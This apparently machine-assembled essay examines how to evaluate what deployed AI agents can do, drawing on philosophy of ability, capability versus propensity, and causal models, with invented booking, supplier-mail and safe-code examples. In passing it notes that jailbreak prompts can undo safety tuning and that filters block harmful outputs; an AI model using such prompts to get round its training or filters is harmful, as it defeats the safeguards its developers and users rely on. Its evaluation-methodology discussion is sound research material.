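# Holding environmental factors fixed when testing what deployed AI agents can do

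## What it means to say that an AI agent can reach a goal

An AI agent is a computer system in which an AI model, usually a large language model, pursues a goal by taking actions as well as producing text. A deployed agent is one that people already use. It consists of a model, the tools it can operate (such as a web browser or a payment form), the permissions its user has granted and the setting in which it runs. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 such products, among them ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and the Perplexity Comet browser. To be included, a product had to do most of its work without continuous user input, make at least three tool calls on its own from a high-level instruction, have write access to a computer, and handle loosely specified tasks.

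A capability evaluation tests what an AI agent can do. Suppose a woman asks her agent to book a table for four at a particular restaurant on Friday evening. The agent opens the booking page, picks a time that suits her calendar, fills in the form and pays the deposit. To find out whether the agent can do this sort of task, an evaluator gives it a few hundred bookings to make, perhaps on a copy of the site, and counts how many end with the right table on the right evening. Safety tests of the whole agent are still uncommon. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of the 30 products they studied.

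The evaluator's count records past attempts, but the user wants to know what would happen in attempts that haven't been made. Suppose the restaurant is full on Friday and someone asks whether the agent can book a table. It is natural to say no, since no sequence of clicks will produce a table, but also natural to say that the agent can book tables and there just isn't one available. *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle, 2023) quotes the philosopher J. L. Austin, who noticed that "can" sometimes ascribes an ability, sometimes only an opportunity, and sometimes both. The two answers about the restaurant don't contradict each other, because the speakers are holding different facts about Friday fixed.

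### The conditional analysis

According to the conditional analysis of ability in philosophy, an agent can do X exactly when it would do X if it tried. Kittle traces the idea from Hume to G. E. Moore, who used "choose" instead of "try" in 1912. Later philosophers switched to "try" after critics pointed out that people do some things without first choosing to, and that they sometimes choose to do something and fail even though they were able to do it.

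*Agents' Abilities* (Jaster 2020) sets out the standard method, which comes from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, for deciding whether a sentence about what would happen is true. One orders all the ways the world could have been by how much they resemble the actual one, and looks at the closest ones in which the agent tries. If the agent succeeds there, the conditional "if it tried, it would succeed" is true. These situations depart from the facts only as far as the trying requires, so a dizzy gymnast is still dizzy and a full restaurant is still full. The plain conditional analysis therefore keeps background facts fixed by default. This default is right for some questions but plainly wrong for others, since a gymnast doesn't lose her general ability to do a handstand by stepping onto a rocking boat.

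### Harding and Sharadin's version for models

Harding and Sharadin carefully adapt this idea to AI in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*. An evaluator first has to choose test items and define success. In their running example, adding two-digit numbers, the items are pairs such as 23 and 34, and success is an output equal to the sum. Everything else about the test, apart from the model itself, belongs to what they call the background conditions. They define the model narrowly, as its architecture and learned parameters, so the prompt's wording, the procedure for sampling an answer and any output filter are background conditions. They regard this boundary as largely a convention. For an agent, the same convention puts tools, permissions, time limits and surroundings among the background conditions, which then include everything in the test except the agent and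 the task.

Harding and Sharadin begin with what they call the orthodox analysis, which they take to be the working assumption of most machine-learning practitioners. It holds that a model can do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably does X across the test items. One advantage of this analysis is that a single lucky success doesn't count as an ability. Another is that it allows for a model that does badly with one prompt and well with another, since failure under poor conditions is no evidence that the model lacks the ability.

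On the orthodox analysis, a model can count as able to do something even if it succeeds only by coincidence. A model told to output 57 whatever it is asked will give the correct answer to 23 + 34 without adding anything. If every prompt in an addition test included the answer in this way, any model that can copy would count as able to add. Less contrived cases occur in practice. BERT, an early language model from Google, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but Harding and Sharadin cite work showing that three crude rules about syntax and shared words could explain most of its success. When researchers wrote new items on which those rules gave wrong answers, the scores fell.

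The proposed repair adds trying to the definition. A model can do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions under which this holds reliably across the test items: if the model's output is best explained by its being directed at X, the model succeeds at X. "Trying" here means that the output is best explained in this way, and using the term doesn't imply that the model has a will or intentions.

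They propose a practical, two-part behavioural test of whether a model is trying. The output should change when the evaluator changes something relevant to the task, and stay the same when she changes something irrelevant. A model that is adding will give a new answer if 23 becomes 24, and will still answer 57 if the question is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34". The model told to say 57 fails on the relevant change. A model told to name a random number between 50 and 60 fails on the irrelevant one, even if it happened to say 57 the first time. A wrong answer can pass, as it should, because a model can try to add and still get the sum wrong.

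The full protocol runs as follows, with invented numbers for the addition case.

1. Fix what counts as the task and as success, and generate many items: 200 pairs of two-digit numbers.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, such as a bare question and a question that follows a few solved examples.
3. Under each set, put every item to the model and record the output.
4. Check each output for trying, by a test chosen in advance, and throw away the outputs that don't pass. Say that with the bare question 150 of the 200 pass, and the other 50 are remarks about the value of doing one's own homework.
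5. See how often the model succeeds on what is left. If it gets 147 of the 150 right, that is 98%, and the model can add. If no set of conditions gives a reliable result, it can't.

The raw score in this example would have been 147 out of 200, or 73.5%, which understates how well the model adds. Harding and Sharadin warn against relying on the protocol when step 4 has removed nearly everything, because five correct sums out of five attempts are not much evidence about sums in general. They also acknowledge that the behavioural test cannot separate two activities that produce the same outputs in all conditions. For a task like translation, nearly every change to the input is relevant, so the second half of the test cannot be applied. In such cases they would look inside the model.

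### Capability and propensity

The 50 discarded outputs are evidence about the model's propensity, not evidence that it can't do arithmetic. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it "tends" to do. In the example above, the model's propensity is reflected in the 75% of items it tries, and its capability in the 98% of those items it gets right. Together they give the 73.5% success rate that a casual observer would have seen (0.75 × 0.98).

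Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that capabilities and propensities also need different mathematics. The usual model of a capability comes from the theory of exams. If θ is the ability of the test-taker and b is the difficulty of an item, the chance of success is σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) and a sets how steeply the curve climbs, so more ability never lowers the chance of success. But a system can have too much of a propensity as well as too little. If a system can choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, the middle option has the highest expected value, $15. A very reckless system will go for the $500 and a timid one will take the $10. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore model a propensity by multiplying two such curves, one rising from a lower limit and one falling toward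 an upper limit, so that the chance of success is highest in a band between them. In their experiments on six families of language models, capabilities and propensities together predicted behaviour better than either did separately.

Training can change how likely a model is to try something without changing whether it would succeed if it tried. Developers commonly tune models on human ratings of their answers, which makes the models produce hate speech far less often. Harding and Sharadin argue that the ability survives, because the tuning changes relatively little in the model and because clever prompts or a small amount of further training can undo its effect. On their account, the model has become less likely to try to produce hate speech but would still succeed if it tried. An evaluator who asks about capability assumes that the model tries, and has to measure separately how likely it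 is to do so.

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines capability without mentioning trying, as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol, partly to avoid attributing intentions to software. Capability in this sense can be observed, but unless the protocol handles refusals separately, a model that refuses to add two numbers gets the same result as one that can't. The definition used below keeps the requirement that conditions be stated, but it also includes trying. Capability means what an agent would reliably achieve if it tried, under stated conditions.

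### Generic and deployment-specific capability

Stating the conditions matters because the same agent can have a capability under one description of them and lack it under another. Harding and Sharadin show this with a content filter, a separate program that screens a model's outputs and stops harmful ones from reaching the user. Real filters miss some harmful outputs, but suppose one caught hate speech every time the model was about to produce it. The model and filter together couldn't produce hate speech. Harding and Sharadin say that the model itself would keep its generic ability to produce it but lack the deployment-specific ability, which is the ability to do so in the setting where people use the model. They compare this to a person who can break vases in general but can't break a particular vase while it is wrapped in thick bubble wrap.

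A model can also do its job without having a generic capability. If it has memorised the answers to a set of questions, it has no general ability to work them out, but it will succeed in a setting where no other questions come up. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man called Kevin who detects forged Ming vases for an auctioneer and has already seen every vase that passes through the house, with its label. He couldn't tell a new forgery from a new original, but he does his job well because he never has to. So neither a generic capability nor a high score in the place of use guarantees the other.

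Jaster describes the same contrast more generally, placing abilities on a scale by how many facts one holds fixed across imagined attempts. At one end, one holds fixed only the agent's stable features and lets the circumstances vary widely. At the other end, one holds fixed every fact about a single occasion, so the agent was able to do whatever it intentionally did and nothing that it tried and failed to do. Most of the abilities people care about are somewhere in between. People often hold fixed everything about the occasion except the agent's motivation, as when they say that a vegetarian could have eaten the steak but didn't want to. An evaluator of a deployed agent does much the same, taking the setting as it is and imagining the agent trying.

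Jaster also replaces the single closest situation with a proportion, so that an agent has an ability if it succeeds in a large enough share of the relevant situations in which it intends to. This is stricter than Harding and Sharadin's "some set of background conditions", which a single well-chosen prompt can satisfy. It also better fits the idea of a generic capability, which is something the agent can do across a suitable range of conditions.

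To evaluate a deployment-specific ability, Harding and Sharadin tell the evaluator to choose test items like those that will come up in the deployment setting, specify which background conditions stay fixed and which may vary, and consider only changes to the input that could really occur in that setting. They don't give a general rule for deciding which conditions to fix. Their one illustration is a commercial chatbot, where they would let the prompt vary because the user controls it and hold everything else fixed because the developer controls it. This is sensible for a chatbot, but it doesn't settle whether to fix or vary conditions that neither the user nor the developer controls, such as a restaurant's bookings for Friday.

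### Objections to conditional analyses

Some philosophers would reject the argument at an earlier step, because they think the conditional analysis is wrong. One set of counterexamples concerns agents who are unable to try. In a case from Keith Lehrer, a man has a pathological aversion to red candy and cannot bring himself to reach for a piece. If he tried to take one he would get one, since the bowl is right in front of him. The conditional is true, but he still can't take the candy. The AI equivalent is a model tuned so perfectly that no prompt could get it to attempt hate speech. The tuning seems to have removed the ability, even if the model would still succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin admit that this is a problem for their view.

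Their fallback reply comes from *Agentive Modals* (2017), in which Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan restrict the analysis to actions that are "practically available" to the agent. An agent can do X if there is some practically available action such that the agent would do X if it tried that action. Mandelkern and his co-authors count an action as available to a person roughly when the person could reasonably decide in favour of it. For a language model, Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring availability by adding up the probabilities of all the strings of text that would count as performing the action, given the input and the background conditions. If no string would count, the action is not available.

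Kearl and Wallace, in *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*, attack the version for people with the case of a patient whose therapist has misled her about her own phobia. She can decide in favour of taking the candy because she doesn't know that she is unable to take it, so Lehrer's objection applies again. This case has little force against Harding and Sharadin's measure, since the probability of an output doesn't depend on what the model would conclude about itself. Their measure has a different weakness, which is that the probability depends on the prompt, and a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's training) can raise it a great deal. We therefore have to specify which prompts count before we can say whether an action is available.

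Kittle's deeper objection is that, on most versions of the analysis, trying to do something is simply acting with that aim, so asking whether an agent is able to try repeats the original question. The extra condition either fails to capture being able to try, which leaves the candy case unsolved, or does capture it and is therefore itself the analysis of ability, which makes the "if" unnecessary.

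Circumstances that mask an ability create the opposite problem, where the agent has the ability but the conditional is false. A swimmer with a cramp would not swim if she tried, but she still has the ability to swim. Jaster argues that adding "and nothing interfered" to "if she tried" doesn't solve this. The list of things that might interfere is endless, and replacing it with "nothing that would stop her" would imply that everyone can do everything. Appealing to normal conditions doesn't always work either. Kittle describes two people who can each memorise a shuffled pack of cards, Mary only while listening to heavy metal and Marty only while listening to classical music, so no single set of conditions brings out the skill in both.

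Kearl and Wallace go furthest, concluding that probably no conditional approach will succeed. They point partly to the record of failures. They also argue that every version assumes the agent is able to perform basic actions, which are those one performs without doing anything else first, like raising an arm. Each version therefore takes for granted part of what it was meant to explain. They include the version David Lewis sketched in notes published after his death. Lewis held that a person is able to do something if some basic action would amount to doing it and no obstacle stands in the way of that action.

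This criticism looks strong against a theory of what ability ultimately is, but it does less damage to an evaluator, who isn't trying to reduce ability to anything. Kearl and Wallace allow that an account of when sentences about ability are true may take some abilities as given. For a software agent, these are easy to identify. It can click, type and send because its tools let it, and an evaluator can check that they do. The "if" also matters here, even if it adds nothing in the theory of action, because whether the agent's clicks get it a table depends partly on the restaurant. The objection from masks has a more practical consequence, which is that an evaluator reporting what an agent can do has to say what the conditions were, rather than use a phrase like "under normal conditions".

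### From answers to actions

Claims about what a question-answering model can do can often leave out the environment. The sum of 23 and 34 is 57 regardless of the date or who else is online. Prompts and sampling settings affect whether the model finds the answer, but nothing outside the exchange affects whether the answer is correct. Staufer and colleagues make the same distinction about harm. A chatbot often causes harm through a person who acts on its output, for example by running malicious code it wrote, while an agent can break into a website itself. An agent succeeds when the world reaches a particular state, which depends on other things besides the agent.

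Suppose an evaluator tests the booking agent on 20 Fridays. On 12 of them the restaurant has a table free when the agent starts, and the agent books it on 11. On the other 8 the restaurant is full and the agent gets nothing. The agent succeeds 55% of the time if the evaluator lets availability vary as it did, 92% of the time if she holds fixed that a table is free, and 0% of the time if she holds fixed that the restaurant is full. The agent itself is the same in all three cases. The 92% is a fair estimate of its skill with booking pages, but its user should expect a 55% success rate if her Fridays resemble the 20 in the test. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the corresponding point about tests for dangerous capabilities, whose significance depends on whether the tested abilities carry over to the environments, tools and permissions in question.

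The test for trying also needs some adjustment. Harding and Sharadin worked it out for text-only language models and left other systems, including those with language models as parts, to later work. Extending it to the booking agent seems straightforward in outline. The booking should change if the request is for Saturday instead of Friday, but not if the "confirm" button is a different colour. However, a language model's attempt at a sum is a single output, while an agent's attempt is a course of action that may run to hundreds of steps, each of which the agent chooses after seeing the result of the last. Many such courses are possible, and some of them change the agent's surroundings.

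An agent that checks the booking page once a minute for a cancellation might get a table that a more patient agent would miss, but checking that often might also lead the site to block it. An evaluator who recorded the site's behaviour on a quiet afternoon and held it fixed would credit the agent with bookings that the real site would have refused. It is safer to hold fixed the number of tables in the dining room, because nothing the agent does on the page changes it. Blocking is someone else's response to the agent, so the test has to account for that response.

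## When a factor outside the agent's control may be held fixed

An evaluator may give a factor the same value in every imagined attempt only if the factor would really have that value whichever of the compared attempts the agent made, and also if it made none. A factor that meets this condition is causally insulated from the attempts, and one that doesn't is responsive. Being outside the agent's control isn't enough. The restaurant's tables and the website's blocking are both outside the booking agent's control, but the evaluator may hold only the tables fixed.

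Control requires much more than influence, though the two are easy to confuse. In *The Shape of Agency* (2021), Shepherd explains that an agent has control over its behaviour when, in carefully specified circumstances, the behaviour repeatedly and flexibly matches its plans. Someone who sends out a mailing has no such control over a spam filter. The sender may not know how the filter works and can't choose its verdict, but a different mailing might have got a different verdict. In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), Carey separates the two by using one term for influence through which an agent gains something and another for influence of any kind, including side effects. Some writers do use "control" for any influence. *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) does this, so "not in control of the filter" would mean there what "insulated"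 means here.

The two distinctions cross. Take an agent that emails suppliers to ask for price quotes:

| | Insulated from the compared attempts | Responsive to them |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent controls it** | The signature on the mail account, if the agent may edit it but none of the compared attempts does | Whether the mail goes out in bulk or one message at a time |
| **Agent doesn't control it** | Whether the mail service is up | Whether a spam filter flags the mail |

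An evaluator who fixed everything the agent doesn't control would treat both entries in the bottom row the same way. The signature is an odd case, but it shows that whether a factor is insulated depends on which attempts are listed. Adding an attempt in which the agent rewrites the signature would move the signature to the right-hand column.

### A bet on a coin in mid-air

The condition comes from a puzzle that Sidney Morgenbesser raised and Michael Slote reported in 1978. In Schaffer's (2004) version, from *Counterfactuals, causal independence and conceptual circularity*, someone tosses a truly random coin, and Lucky bets on heads while it is in the air. The coin lands tails and he loses. It seems clear that if Lucky had bet tails, he would have won.

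David Lewis's method, which looks at the situations most like the actual one, has trouble showing that Lucky would have won if he had bet tails. If he bets tails, one situation keeps the fact that the coin landed tails, while another keeps the fact that he lost, with the coin landing heads instead. Lewis's rules for measuring resemblance rank neither situation as closer, so they support only the claim that Lucky might have won. Schaffer proposes counting resemblance only in facts that are causally independent of the supposition. The coin's fall is independent of the bet, so keeping it makes a situation closer, but keeping the loss doesn't, because the loss depends on the bet. Schaffer also gives a contrasting case, and the contrast applies directly to agents. If Lucky had swatted the coin in mid-air, we could say only that he might have won, not that he would have.

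*Morgenbesser's Coin and Counterfactuals with True Components* (2009) pairs the coin with an example of Tichý's that has the opposite result. Fred always takes his hat when it rains, and takes it half the time when it is fine. Today it is raining and he has his hat. Although he took it, it is false that he would have taken it if the day had been fine. Causal independence explains why a speaker may hold the coin's fall fixed but not Fred's taking his hat. Timing can't explain the difference, because both events come after the moment at which the supposition departs from history.

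People rely on the same principle in ordinary regret and relief. Phillips (2007), in *Morgenbesser cases and closet determinism*, describes a man who narrowly misses a plane that then crashes because of a random event. He thinks he would probably be dead if he had caught it, so he is holding the crash fixed.

Slote himself rejected the verdict on the coin and thought the right reply to Lucky was that the coin might have come up differently. Loewenstein, in *Morgenbesser's Coin*, defends a similar view with a machine that fires a photon at two slits, the left for heads and the right for tails. If we went back to just before the bet, changed it and let events run forward again, nothing would guarantee that the photon took the same slit. In a deterministic world, the coin would land the same way. Loewenstein suspects that people expect the same result here too because most outcomes in daily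 life are close enough to settled in advance that chance is hard to notice, but doesn't claim to have a conclusive proof.

This dispute matters less for measuring success rates than it might seem. Suppose the agent got no quotes last Tuesday because a randomly chosen server failed. Who is right about the coin affects whether the agent would have got quotes that day by writing to the suppliers differently. But both sides can agree on which way of writing does better on average over many Tuesdays, because the average difference between two attempts equals the difference between their averages, whether the runs in each pair share the same luck or draw it separately.

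Goodsell (2021) gives a more troubling argument in *Tossing Morgenbesser's Coin*. Infinitely many coins, with no causal connection between them, all happen to land heads. For any one coin, it seems that if the others had landed in a mixed pattern, with infinitely many heads and infinitely many tails, that coin would still have landed heads. But the others form a mixed pattern exactly when the whole collection does, since one coin can't turn a finite number of heads or tails into an infinite number. If equivalent suppositions have the same consequences, then that coin would also have landed heads had the whole collection been mixed. The same reasoning applies to every coin, so they would all have landed heads, which contradicts the supposition that the collection was mixed. Goodsell concludes that Morgenbesser was wrong. One could instead reject the principle about equivalent suppositions.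 Causal models in effect do this, because the modeller must specify which coins she is setting, and setting every coin but one is a different operation from setting every coin.

### The condition in a structural causal model

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations, where each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of its causes and a chance term. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* models a coin bet this way, with B for taking a bet on heads, H for the coin landing heads and W for getting the reward, each equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no. We can write the equations as H = U, where U is chance, and W = B × H. To find what would happen if someone took the bet, we replace the equation for B with B = 1, an operation written do(B = 1). The equation for H doesn't include B, so H is the same under do(B = 1) and do(B = 0), but W differs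 between them if the coin lands heads.

Setting a variable is different from seeing it take a value. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, trained an agent on T-shaped mazes in which the reward pill was always on the left when the floor was sand and on the right when it was grass. When the pill was on the left, the agent went left with an estimated probability of 0.996. When the experimenters set the pill's position without regard to the floor, the probability fell to 0.536. The agent had mostly been following the floor, so the first figure overstated its skill at finding pills. An evaluator who judges from a log of past runs whether a factor is insulated from the agent can make a similar mistake. If an agent tends to send bulk mail on Mondays and the mail service tends to fail on Mondays, outages will be correlated with bulk mail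 even though the mail doesn't cause them.

When the attempt is set from outside, it also can't be used to infer what the earlier circumstances must have been. Schwarz, in *The Mystery of Agency*, imagines Jack, who can take a bus into town for £2 or hire a limousine for £2,000. Jack would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, but it would be silly to advise him to hire it on the grounds that he would then be rich. His choice of transport doesn't affect his bank balance before the trip.

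The condition can now be stated exactly. Let a and a′ be any two of the compared attempts, with "no attempt" among them, and let u be one complete setting of the chance terms. Write F(a, u) for the value of the factor F under do(A = a) when chance takes the setting u. F is insulated from the compared attempts if and only if

F(a, u) = F(a′, u) for all compared a and a′, and for every u.

The formula requires the same value, which is stricter than requiring the same frequency. If Lucky can bet heads or tails on a fair coin, he wins half the time either way, but on any particular toss, switching his bet changes whether he wins. Schaffer uses this point against a proposal to replace causal independence with probabilistic independence. Noordhof, in *Morgenbesser’s coin, counterfactuals and independence*, replies with a variation on the hat example. This time Fred took his hat without noticing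 the rain, so the rain didn't cause him to take it. But if the day had been fine, he might have noticed and left the hat at home. Holding the hat fixed would therefore be a mistake, and the formula gives the right answer because it compares values across attempts, regardless of what caused the actual value. Similarly, a filter that passed this morning's message without checking it, because the sender was on an approved list, would still be responsive if a bulk mailing would have triggered a check.

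Schaffer notes that requiring insulation seems circular, because many theories explain causation in terms of what would have happened otherwise, but he thinks the circle is harmless. An evaluator can in any case check insulation by experiment. *Causal Influence Detection* shows that if the agent picks its actions at random, with every action having some chance, and a variable in the next state is statistically independent of the action, then it will be independent under every other way of choosing actions from that starting state. So one well-designed experiment per starting state is enough in principle. A run in which the agent never sends bulk mail isn't enough, because it leaves out the action that matters. However, this test looks for a statistical dependence, and it would find none between Lucky's choice of side and his winning if the experimenter couldn't see the coin.

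Simulators allow a stricter check of whether a factor responds to the agent. Déletang and colleagues pass a single random seed to every part of the simulation, so that an analyst can rewind to any step, change something and run a new branch with the same random events. In less careful software, the same seed can still produce different events. If one attempt makes the program draw an extra random number, every later draw may shift, and factors the agent doesn't affect will appear to respond to its actions.

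A test for insulation has to let everything between the attempt and the factor vary. Suppose the filter reacts to a sender's reputation score and the score reacts to bulk mail. Holding the score fixed would make the filter look insulated when it isn't. For this reason, a related experiment that Google DeepMind (2022) describes for finding the arrows in a causal graph is unsuitable for testing insulation, since it checks whether changing A changes B when all other variables are held fixed.

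Almost no factor near the agent strictly meets this condition. Schaffer points out that even a spoken bet disturbs the air and so, very slightly, the coin. In practice, a factor is insulated enough if letting it respond to the agent would change the estimated success rates by less than the margin the evaluator cares about. The evaluator must use some judgement to choose this margin, but can state it in advance.

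### Supplier quotes by evening

An agent has to collect quotes from a firm's suppliers by evening. It can send one bulk message or write to each supplier individually. The mail service is up with probability 0.9 whatever the agent does, and if it is down no quotes arrive. If the service is up and the spam filter doesn't flag the mail, bulk mail succeeds with probability 1.0 and individual mail with probability 0.8, because writing individually takes longer and some suppliers hear too late. If the filter flags the mail, either method succeeds with probability 0.2. The filter flags bulk mail with probability 0.7 and individual mail with probability 0.1. (All these numbers are invented.)

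An evaluator runs a test on a quiet afternoon, sees that the filter lets the mail through, and builds "not flagged" into her test environment. She gets 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.90 for bulk mail and 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for individual mail, and recommends bulk mail. With a filter that responds, the chances are

- bulk mail: 0.9 × (0.3 × 1.0 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.9 × 0.44 = 0.396
- individual mail: 0.9 × (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.9 × 0.74 = 0.666

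so her recommendation is the wrong way round.

| What the evaluator does | Bulk mail | Individual mail |
|---|---|---|
| Freezes "not flagged", lets the service vary | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Lets the filter respond, lets the service vary | 0.396 | 0.666 |
| Lets the filter respond, holds the service "up" | 0.44 | 0.74 |

Holding the service "up", as in the last row, is legitimate. The figures are higher than in the row above because they leave out evenings when the service is down, but they correctly measure what each method would achieve on an evening when the service is working.

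The reason for the difference is visible in the formula for an attempt's overall chance of success. With Y = 1 for success,

P(Y = 1 | do(A = a)) = Σ P(F = f | do(A = a)) × P(Y = 1 | do(A = a), F = f),

where the sum runs over the possible values f of some factor. For the mail service the first term is the same for every attempt, 0.9 for "up" and 0.1 for "down", so fixing the service removes the same evenings from each side of the comparison. For the filter the first term depends on the attempt. Fixing "not flagged" keeps 90% of the evenings on which the agent writes individually and only 30% of those on which it sends bulk mail, then compares the two as if nothing had been lost.

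The evaluator did observe the filter's verdict, but only for the attempt the agent made, and a different attempt could have changed it. Suppose a random number between 0 and 1 is drawn each evening, and the filter flags bulk mail if the number is below 0.7 and individual mail if it is below 0.1. Individual mail gets past the filter on 90% of evenings. On 60% of all evenings, the number lies between 0.1 and 0.7, so individual mail would pass and bulk mail would be flagged. An evaluator who sees an individual message get through and assumes that bulk mail would have got through too will therefore be wrong two times in three.

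Causal modellers call these two comparisons the total effect and the controlled direct effect. The total effect of sending bulk rather than individual mail is the difference in success rate when everything downstream responds, 0.396 − 0.666 = −0.27. The controlled direct effect is the difference when the experimenter sets an intermediate variable to the same chosen value in both attempts. With the filter set to "not flagged", it is 0.90 − 0.72 = +0.18. With the filter set to "flagged", it is zero because both methods succeed equally often. "Controlled" refers to the experimenter's control, not the agent's. Causal Incentives' *UAI 2023 tutorial* (2023) uses "direct" in the same sense: A directly causes B, relative to a set of variables, if changing A changes B even with the others held fixed.

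Freezing a responsive factor measures a direct effect, which is sometimes what one wants to know. If the firm is considering asking its suppliers to put the agent on their approved lists, it can use the +0.18 to choose a method for after they have done so. But it would be a mistake to report that figure as what the agent would achieve with the filter in place.

One can also isolate the part of an effect that passes through someone else's response. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) considers an AI system and a clinician who both influence a patient's treatment. Changing the AI's action in the model gives its total effect on the patient, but not the part that passes through the clinician. To isolate that part, one deactivates the direct arrow from the AI's action to the outcome and lets the clinician react to the changed action. The same operation on the mail example keeps the speed and reach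 of individual mail but lets the filter react as if to bulk mail. The chance of success is then 0.9 × (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.342, compared with 0.666 for ordinary individual mail. The filter's reaction alone therefore lowers the chance of success by 0.324, and bulk mail's speed raises it again by only 0.054.

Holding an insulated factor fixed is allowed, but it can still change which attempt is best. Suppose the agent has a third option, telephoning the suppliers, which works with probability 0.70 whether or not the mail service is up. If the service is held "up", individual mail is the best option, with a success probability of 0.74. If the service can fail one evening in ten, that probability falls to 0.666 and the telephone is best. Both rankings are correct. The first applies if the agent can check the mail service before it starts, and the second applies if it must commit to an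 option in the morning.

### A safe with an unknown code

Insulation seems too weak a condition for holding a factor fixed when the agent lacks information it needs. Suppose an agent has to open a safe but doesn't know the four-digit code, which is 4729. No key press changes the code, so it is insulated and the evaluator may hold it fixed. One of the 10,000 codes the agent could enter is 4729, and entering it would open the safe every time. But the evaluator would be wrong to report on these grounds that the agent can reliably open the safe.

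The trouble comes from what she has counted as an attempt. An attempt is the policy by which the agent pursues the goal, and an agent that doesn't know the code has no reason to press 4729 rather than anything else. Schwarz discusses a physician, Jill, whose patient has a minor skin condition. Jill has one drug that would relieve the symptoms. She also has two others, one that would cure the patient and one that would kill him, but she can't tell which is which. She knows that she can cure him, but she doesn't know how. Schwarz concludes that "curing the patient" is the wrong description of Jill's option when asking what she should do, because a suitable description can't draw on facts beyond her evidence. By the same standard, the agent with the safe has the option of guessing a code. Guessing succeeds once in 10,000 times, whether the code is held fixed at 4729 or at any other number.

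Santorio's *Ability Modals as Causal Modals* gives a partial account that doesn't mention knowledge. On this account, someone is able to do something only if they are in a state that is causally sufficient for the result, given the background circumstances. In calm air, an expert darts player's intention to hit the target is sufficient, while a beginner's isn't. Santorio also describes a player, Clem, who always hits the board but can't control which half. She is able to hit the top or bottom half, but it isn't right to say that she is able to hit the top half, or that she is able to hit the bottom half. Similarly, the agent is able to enter some code without being able to enter the correct one. However, if the background circumstances include the fact that the code is 4729, an intention to press 4729 is causally sufficient for entering the correct code. Santorio doesn't specify which states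 count, and the safe example shows that the account needs a restriction like Schwarz's.

Holding the code fixed means using the same code for every attempt at one test item. As a precaution, the evaluator can still use different codes for different items, so that a policy of always typing 4729 opens one safe and fails on nearly all the others. If she used the same safe for every item, an agent that could remember earlier runs might learn the code, and the test would no longer measure what the agent could do with an unfamiliar code.

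An agent that doesn't know the code may still be able to open the safe by trying all 10,000 codes, which takes just under 14 hours at five seconds a try. If the agent has a full day and the safe has no lockout, it is certain to succeed. If the safe locks permanently after three wrong codes, the agent's chance of success is 3 in 10,000. The agent's attempts don't change the code, but they can trigger the lockout, so an evaluator who tested the agent with the lockout held off would wrongly report that success is certain.

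### Goals that would come about anyway

If the suppliers send out their price lists every afternoon without being asked, an agent told to get quotes by evening will succeed whatever it does. The conditional analysis would credit the agent with the ability to get quotes, since it would succeed if it tried. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) exclude such cases from their definition of control. They define someone in control as able to choose goals that are realistic but "not a foregone conclusion", and reliably able to reach them. Humanity therefore doesn't control the sunrise, even though anyone whose goal was for the sun to rise would achieve it every day. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) places a similar "but for" requirement on intention. An agent intends an outcome only if it could have made another decision under which the outcome would not have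 occurred, so a recommender system that couldn't influence whether its user fell asleep did not intend to cause the user's sleep.

This is why the comparison includes making no attempt. In the price list example, the goal is insulated, so the total effect of trying is zero. In most cases, trying accounts for some of the success rate but not all of it. Suppose the mail service is up and quotes arrive unasked on 60% of evenings, independently of what happens to the agent's mail. An agent that writes individually then has quotes by evening with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.26 = 0.896. A scorecard would show 90%, but the agent's work adds only about 30 percentage points to the 60% that would have occurred without it.

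The comparison with doing nothing can mislead in the other direction. Suppose a colleague checks at four o'clock and writes to the suppliers herself if the agent hasn't. The quotes arrive either way, so the total effect of the agent's attempt is again zero, even though the agent clearly can get quotes and does when it tries. Holding the colleague's inaction fixed is a poor way to show this, because she responds to what the agent does and the real office doesn't contain a colleague who never steps in. It is better to report the success rates with and without an attempt separately. To learn whether the agent's mail would have been enough by itself, an evaluator can test it in a week when the colleague is on holiday, since her absence then doesn't depend on what the agent does.

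### One act, a policy and many copies

An agent's actions can together affect a factor that no single one of them would affect. In the model that Déletang and colleagues use, the state of the world at each step depends on its previous state, the agent's previous action and chance. Any of the agent's earlier actions may therefore have shaped the conditions it faces now.

Suppose the suppliers' mail systems recalculate every sender's reputation overnight. This evening's choice between bulk and individual mail can't affect this evening's reputation, which was set last night, but a policy of sending bulk mail every day can affect the reputation on later evenings. If a month of that raised the chance of a flag on individual mail from 0.1 to 0.5, the success rate of individual mail with the service up would drop from 0.74 to 0.50. An evaluator who tested single evenings, each starting from a clean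 account, would miss this drop. The randomised experiment in *Causal Influence Detection* checks for effects on the next state, so it would also miss the drop if it looked only at the same evening.

The same problem arises on a larger scale when many copies of an agent run at once. Suppose a mail provider blocks any company that sends more than 500 messages a day, and a company runs 20 copies of an agent that each send 40. The total is 800, so the provider blocks the company. Removing any one copy still leaves 760 messages, so the block is insulated from what each copy does. A copy tested alone sends only 40 messages, so the absence of a block looks insulated too. Both comparisons are correct, but neither reveals that deploying all 20 copies causes the block. Similarly, thousands of identical small trades can move a market price even when one alone would barely affect it.

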